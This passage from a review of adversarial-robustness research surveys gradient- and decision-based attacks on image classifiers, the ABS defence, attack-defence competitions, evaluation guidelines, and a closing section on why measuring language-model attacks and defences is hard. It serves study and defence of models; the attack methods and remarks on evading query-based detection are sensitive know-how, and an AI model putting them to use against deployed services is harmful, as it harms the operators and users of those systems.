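| Carlini-Wagner | 88.8 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 53.8 |
| PGD | 87.8 | 74.8 | 53.6 | 24.8 |
| Linear-region | 73.6 | 25.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

At a limit of 2.0, a tester using the best of the established attacks would have reported 53.6% accuracy when the true figure was at most 3.2%. An ordinary MNIST network scored 0.2% at that limit, so the special training had given almost no L2 robustness. The training targeted L∞ changes, and this result does not refute claims about those. Even an earlier evaluation that kept the best of 11 attacks for each image had brought accuracy no lower than 35% at a limit of 1.5.

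Across nine networks on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the linear-region attack was never more than 5 percentage points worse than the best result, while each competing attack was at least 50 points worse than it in some test. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better on average. The linear-region attack is therefore most useful for guarding against rare but very large errors.

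It is also slow, taking 150 hours on one GPU for 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 18 minutes per image, compared with 55 hours for Carlini-Wagner and less than a minute for DeepFool. It works only on piecewise linear networks, and Croce and colleagues had to change how their largest network normalised its images to attack it. On that network, the attack performed about as well as PGD.

### The Brendel-Bethge attack

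The Boundary Attack estimates the direction of the boundary by trial and error, and each query gives only a yes-or-no answer. A gradient gives that direction in a single calculation. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes an attack that also starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the boundary, but uses gradients to choose each step.

At the current image x̃, the attack calculates the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the correct class and for the strongest wrong class. On the boundary this difference is zero. Its gradient b points at right angles to the boundary. The next step δ solves

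min ‖x − x̃ − δ‖ₚ such that 0 ≤ x̃ + δ ≤ 1, b·δ = c and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r.

Each step brings the attack as close as possible to the original x under the chosen distance measure, subject to three conditions. Pixel values must stay in the allowed range. The step must change the difference by c, the amount that would bring it to zero and land the attack on the boundary if the boundary were flat. The step must also stay within a limit set by r, so that it is short enough for the flat approximation to hold. Solving this optimization problem adds little to the running time, and the same scheme works for L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 and L∞.

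Staying at the boundary also helps against gradient masking. A defended model's gradient may vanish around the original image, where most attacks start. At the boundary, two classes have equal scores and a small change decides between them, so the gradient is more likely to be informative. This attack would still fail on a model that has no gradients or whose gradients are also wrong at the boundary, whereas the Boundary Attack would be unaffected.

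Brendel, Rauber and their co-authors tested the attack on six models, using 1,000 images for each. Five models had defences: adversarial training on MNIST, adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a provable defence by Kolter and Wong, defensive distillation, and logit pairing (a variant of adversarial training). The sixth was an undefended ResNet-50. The table gives the median perturbation distance for L2, and the model's remaining accuracy for L∞ at a fixed perturbation limit chosen for each model. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

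| Model | L2: Carlini-Wagner | L2: DDN | L2: Brendel-Bethge | L∞: PGD | L∞: Brendel-Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, MNIST | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Distillation, MNIST | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Logit pairing, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 53.3% | 42.5% |
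| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The new attack matched or beat the other attacks in every comparison here, though its lead was very small on distillation and on CIFAR-10. A version of PGD with a different optimiser reduced some of the L∞ gaps and slightly outperformed the new attack in one targeted test, on logit pairing. The comparison was unusually fair because the team tried up to 96 settings for the rival attacks.

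The median of 1.15 in the first row also fits the results of the linear-region attack. On an MNIST network trained by the same method, that attack left 73.6% of images correctly classified at a limit of 1.0 and 25.8% at 1.5, so its median lies between those limits. The two attacks search very differently but give consistent results, so the Carlini-Wagner figure of 3.24 was nearly three times too high.

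The L2 attack usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, compared with several hundred for Carlini-Wagner. Changing the L2 attack's one important setting by a factor of 100 in either direction altered its performance by less than 15%. Running it once instead of five times, with a single setting, reduced performance by 15 to 19%, so repeats were still worthwhile. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, later became a common standard for testers with access to gradients.

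### Later decision-based attacks

Researchers who could see only a model's decisions kept the Boundary Attack's basic idea and worked on its cost. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, pointed out that it throws away every rejected step, although a rejection also shows where the boundary lies. Their attack sends a batch of B small random changes uᵢ from a point on the boundary and computes

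(1/B) Σ φᵢuᵢ,

where φᵢ is +1 if the image stays misclassified and −1 if it does not. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, so it estimates the gradient's direction from decisions alone. The attack moves that way, then searches along the line to the original until it is back at the boundary.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries, compared with 31.95 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.84 and 2.71. The gap shrinks with more queries, and on MNIST it had almost closed by 20,000 (1.48 and 1.50). Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, so they showed that HopSkipJump is much faster but not whether it eventually finds a smaller perturbation. The Boundary Attack's 2017 score on ResNet-50, reached after far more queries, corresponds to a distance of about 0.12.

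Speed matters most to someone attacking a service over the internet. Google's image service had a limit of 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, so 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours. A service can also look for long runs of nearly identical images, and decision-based attacks are still vulnerable to this. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that they often need tens of thousands of highly similar queries.

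Recent attacks need fewer queries because they search fewer dimensions or use gradients from a substitute model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum, which carries information from earlier steps into the next one. On the ImageNet network Inception-v4, with 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump reached a mean L2 distance of 11.65. The new method reached 9.30 by itself, 3.92 when it drew its random directions from a smaller space, and 3.05 with gradients from two substitute models. Most of the gain on this network came from these additions rather than from momentum. QEBA, a 2020 attack that also searches a smaller space, reached 3.66 without a substitute model. Momentum helped more on the Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, where the new method by itself reached 7.21, compared with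 10.64 for HopSkipJump.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) credit the Boundary Attack with introducing the decision-based setting, but argue that later work concentrated on shrinking a perturbation and neglected the bottleneck in targeted attacks, which is finding a good starting direction. Their attack rotates, crops and recolours an example of the target class to produce many varied directions, and checks each with a single query. With 5,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.03, it succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump.

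The same attack succeeded on only 5.7% of images against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 1.2%. Yuan and colleagues ran no gradient-based attack on that network, so it is unclear from their figures how much of the resistance is real and how much comes from the small query budget.

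## Testing defences and setting standards for evaluation

Rauber also worked on defences. In 2018 he and Lukas Schott were joint first authors of a paper, written with Bethge and Brendel, that proposed a defence called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). He then helped organise a public competition between attacks and defences and write a guide to testing.

### Analysis by Synthesis

An ordinary classifier learns what separates the classes, so it may give a confident answer for an image that resembles none of them. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate model of what each handwritten digit looks like. Their classifier, ABS (analysis by synthesis), uses each model to reconstruct the image and chooses the digit whose model fits it best.

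The model for each digit is a variational autoencoder. One half compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and the other half, the decoder G, turns such a list back into an image. A decoder trained only on sevens produces images that look like sevens. To classify an image x, ABS computes a score for every digit y (leaving out constants):

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − K(z) ].

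The first term penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction, and σ sets how heavily. K(z) penalises lists of numbers that would be unusual for that digit. ABS tries 8,000 random lists for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It does not use the compressing half at this stage, because that half is an ordinary network that an attacker could fool.

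The scores then become probabilities:

p(y|x) = (e^{αℓ_y} + η) / Σ_c (e^{αℓ_c} + η),

where α is a scaling factor and η a small constant. Suppose η is 0.01. For a clear digit, the exponential might be 1 for the right class and almost 0 for the other nine, which gives a probability of 1.01/1.10, or 92%. For random noise, the best class might reach only 0.0001. Without η that class would still get almost 100%, but with η it gets about 10%, the same as a guess. Schott and colleagues tested this by altering noise until a network was 90% confident that it showed a particular digit. They managed it with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, but not with ABS.

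A second version, Binary ABS, first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. This loses little information on MNIST, where most pixels are already almost black or white.

The design also allows a lower bound on the minimum L2 perturbation, whereas attacks give only upper bounds. Ignoring K(z), let r be the distance from the image to the best reconstruction of the correct digit, and d the distance to the best reconstruction of any other digit. A perturbation of length ε can raise r by at most ε and lower d by at most ε. The model's answer therefore cannot change as long as r + ε < d − ε, so the minimum perturbation is at least (d − r)/2. For example, if r = 2 and d = 5, it is at least 1.5.

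With K(z) included, the bound averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method by Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko. The bound holds only if the search finds the closest reconstruction for each wrong digit, because missing one makes d too large. Schott and colleagues found the search very reliable in practice, though this doesn't prove that it always finds the closest reconstruction.

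### The Pointwise Attack and the results

For L0, which counts changed pixels, the group wrote a new decision-based attack, the Pointwise Attack. It adds salt-and-pepper noise until the model makes an error. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time and restores each to its original value if the image stays misclassified, repeating this until it can't restore any more. A quite different set of changed pixels might be smaller than the one it finds. On ABS, ten runs of the attack reduced the median number of changed pixels from 182.5 with noise alone to 22.

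The group also built Latent Descent, an attack designed specifically for ABS, which repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the model's best reconstruction of it as the most likely wrong digit. With this and the attacks in Foolbox, the group compared ABS with the leading defence of the time, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Madry's group trained its network on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), within an L∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST. The table uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and higher values mean a more robust model.

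| | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, binarised input | Madry and colleagues | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, median distance | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| L2, accuracy at 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 39% | 80% |
| L∞, median distance | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| L∞, accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| L0, median pixels | 9 | 11 | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| L0, accuracy at 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 82% | 78% |

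All five models classified about 99% of unaltered images correctly. ABS was clearly the most robust against L2 attacks. Both versions of ABS were far ahead against L0 attacks, where the network of Madry and colleagues was less robust than an undefended one.

ABS kept only 8% accuracy under L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Binary ABS had the largest median L∞ distance, but its accuracy at that limit was 77%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network from Madry's group. Schott and colleagues point out that Madry's group had trained for exactly 0.3, and that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. An ordinary network with binarised input matched the median distance of Madry's network, so rounding provides a good deal of L∞ robustness on MNIST. Rounding does not help under L2, where Binary ABS was only about level with Madry's network. Neither version of ABS was strong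 under all three measures.

These figures are upper bounds, and at least one was too high. The Boundary Attack found a median L2 distance of 1.4 for Madry's network, while the original paper had reported more than 5. The later Brendel-Bethge attack found an even smaller median on a network trained the same way. The figures for ABS may also be too high, because its built-in search prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. Schott and colleagues conceded that this "might give the model an unfair advantage" and released the trained model for others to attack. Rauber also published a complete reimplementation, *Analysis by Synthesis*, with the raw data behind the accuracy curves. He believed it was equivalent to the original but did not guarantee it.

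### Was it the first robust model on MNIST?

The paper, which has "towards" in its title, sets a demanding standard for calling MNIST solved. A model must reach at least 99% accuracy, and its adversarial images must look to people as if they could belong to either class. ABS met the first condition, and the group presented sample images in support of the second.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that changes an image of a digit until people see a different digit, while keeping the change within the limits that robustness tests use. A model that keeps its original answer is then wrong, but a standard test would count it as robust. The automated version of the attack found the most similar training image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original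 to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered images by hand. Forty people labelled both sets. At an L∞ limit of 0.4, people changed their answer for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

On the images where people changed their answer, Binary ABS matched their answers 8% of the time, ABS 18% and an undefended network 51%. Binary ABS had a reported accuracy of 60% at the same limit, so part of its apparent robustness came from failing to respond to changes that altered people's answers. The sample was small (100 automated and 50 handmade images), but the gap between 8% and 51% is too large to be explained by chance. Every defended model did worse than the undefended one, so the problem extends beyond ABS to the general practice of ranking models by how large a change they withstand.

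Schott and colleagues wrote in the ABS paper that MNIST was far from solved, but Tramèr and colleagues cite the paper for the view that robust classification on MNIST is "close to solved". The two groups agree on this more than the citation suggests.

ABS also did poorly when the attacker could choose the distance measure. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes ABS as weak under L∞ and Binary ABS as weak under L2. A network trained against several measures at once reached 58.4% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if it withstood L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) concludes that MNIST is still a useful benchmark, because the tricks that work for L∞ become a disadvantage under several measures. ABS was therefore an advance on L2 and L0, but not a generally robust model.

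ABS performed poorly on harder images. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly, while Madry's group had reported 46% for its CIFAR-10 network under attack. Using a separate autoencoder for every class also requires a lot of computation when there are many classes. In a review of defences, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images. Schott and colleagues hoped that better generative models would help.

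### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Schott and colleagues had chosen the attacks on their own defence, whereas in a competition the attacks come from people who want the defence to fail. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes such a competition for the NIPS 2018 machine-learning conference, with one track for robust models, one for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks. In the previous year's contest, attackers could not query the models and had to submit images that might fool any of them. In 2018, an attack could query each model up to 1,000 times per image and received only the predicted class.

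The models classified small colour photographs, 64 by 64 pixels, into the 200 classes of the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The organisers supplied baseline attacks, including a shortened Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, both of which are in Foolbox. They ran each new model against the five best attacks and each new attack against the five best models. If A₅ is the set of the five best attacks and ŝₐ is the adversarial version of image s that attack a found, then

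model score = median over s of [ min over a in A₅ of ‖s − ŝₐ‖₂ ].

A higher score was better for a model. An attack's score, for which lower was better, was its median distance over all images and the five best models. An attack that found no adversarial example received the distance to a plain grey image.

The scores depend on which entries are in the top five, which in turn depends on the scores. To get around this, the organisers planned regular rounds in which all entries were tested against each other on ten images, the better half were tested again on twenty, and so on until ten models and ten attacks remained. The final used 500 secret images. Models had to give the same output for the same image every time and could not store earlier queries, which ruled out defences based on random noise or on detecting a long series of similar images. Finalists had to publish their code.

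*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted track, reports that more than 60 teams took part. Based on correspondence with competitors, it also reports that most winning models used variants of ensemble adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images made with other networks. TRADES, the defence from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), trains a network to classify images correctly and to give similar outputs for an image and a slightly altered copy. It came first among about 2,000 submissions, with a mean L2 distance 11.41% above the runner-up's. The official score was a median, so the official winning margin may have been different.

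The contest allowed less than a thousandth of the queries that the Boundary Attack had needed to converge on an ImageNet network. It therefore measured resistance to an attacker with few queries, which is closer to an attack on a real service, and probably greatly overestimated the minimum perturbation.

### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, Rauber and Brendel published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with seven researchers from Google Brain and MIT, including Madry. The paper presents its positions jointly and lists its authors by how much they contributed to the text, with Rauber fifth of nine.

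Carlini and colleagues first ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can refute the claim that the defence works. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes up to 1.5, an attack that needs a larger change does not refute the claim, and neither does a successful attack under L∞. The attacker should know how the defence works, as in cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

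In the guide, Carlini and colleagues call above all for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their developers tuned them on older defences. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study attackers who are unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. They want defenders to try their hardest to break their own work, even when security isn't the motive. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a determined search may find it.

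A search can still fail without the tester noticing, so the guide describes results that should raise suspicion:

- An attack succeeds less often when it may make larger changes.
- An attack with no limit on distance fails on some images. It could always turn the image into a real example of another class.
- A model beats random guessing at an L∞ limit of 0.5. That limit is enough to turn any image plain grey.
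- An attack without gradients beats one with gradients, which suggests gradient masking.
- Doubling the number of steps improves the attack, which means that it had not finished.

The ABS results contain some of these warning signs. On Madry's network, the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 1.4, while the best attack using the network's own gradients found them at 4.8. According to the guide, an adaptive attack should also outperform all others, but Latent Descent, which was designed for ABS, did not. It reached 2.7 on ABS, against 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients, and 2.6 on Binary ABS, against 1.4. A stronger adaptive attack may well exist.

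Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, while Madry's defence, one of the strongest of the time, did not. They also call for more independent testing, estimating that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

### Automated attacks and tests of the attacks

Testers wanted a method they could run without designing an attack each time. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, and a score-based attack that needs no gradients. The variety helps because a defence can resist one attack much better than another. One defence kept 32.32% accuracy under its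 developers' own PGD attack, but 8.16% under AutoAttack's version of PGD and 0.71% under FAB.

AutoAttack also made public rankings practical because everyone could run the same test. RobustBench uses it to rank defended models, and Hein's group at the University of Tübingen helps maintain the ranking.

However, a fixed test can't adapt to a new defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Brendel and Madry, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is compatible with using AutoAttack as a minimum test that exposes weak defences, as long as those that pass are also tested with attacks designed for them.

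Roland Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini then looked for a way to test the attack itself. Their active test, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plants an adversarial example for the attack to find:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Create slightly altered copies of an image, some well inside the allowed distance and some exactly at its limit.
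3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups without error.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the unaltered image.

The copies at the limit are built to be adversarial, so a competent attack should succeed on at least 95% of images. The tester also tries random changes, because the test is too easy if they can pass it.

One defence, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack, and nobody had broken it. The attack originally used to evaluate it found the planted example for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a coding error that let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

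The test also missed two of thirteen faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly but tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues also say that the test may be hard or impossible to adapt to classifiers based on generative models, and they cite ABS, Rauber's own defence, as an example.

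### Language models

By 2025 much of the field had moved from image classifiers to large language models. In *Position* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that this move has made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. They note that even the "toy" problem of small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade.

A tester can define a successful attack on an image classifier exactly. The model must give a wrong class, and no pixel may have changed by more than a set amount, such as 8/255. "Harmful" text has no such definition. The input has no natural limit either, because a language model should not produce harmful text, whatever the user writes. Gradients help less with text because it changes in whole units instead of by small amounts. Rando and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which people still found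 stronger attacks than algorithms did. An attacker who has the model's weights can also change the model itself.

Measurements can also be unreliable. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can be wrong. Some researchers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge may score almost perfectly and still miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses every request looks safe but is useless. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

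Several of the 2019 checks have no direct equivalent for language models. For example, a tester cannot confirm that an attack improves as the allowed distance grows if no distance is defined. But the 2019 guide did not require a distance, and gave the example of malware detection, where the attacker may change a program in any way that keeps it working. A threat model for language models could likewise be based on what the attacker knows and can do, and attacks would still have to be adaptive. The problem of judging harm is harder to solve, because people can disagree about whether a text is dangerous more easily than about whether a program runs.

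Rando and colleagues show that progress in adversarial machine learning for language models is hard to measure, but their paper's full title goes further and says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". The difficulties also vary by research area. In their comparison of six areas, membership inference (working out whether a given text was in the training data) has problems of definition and repeatability, but not of finding attacks or building principled defences.
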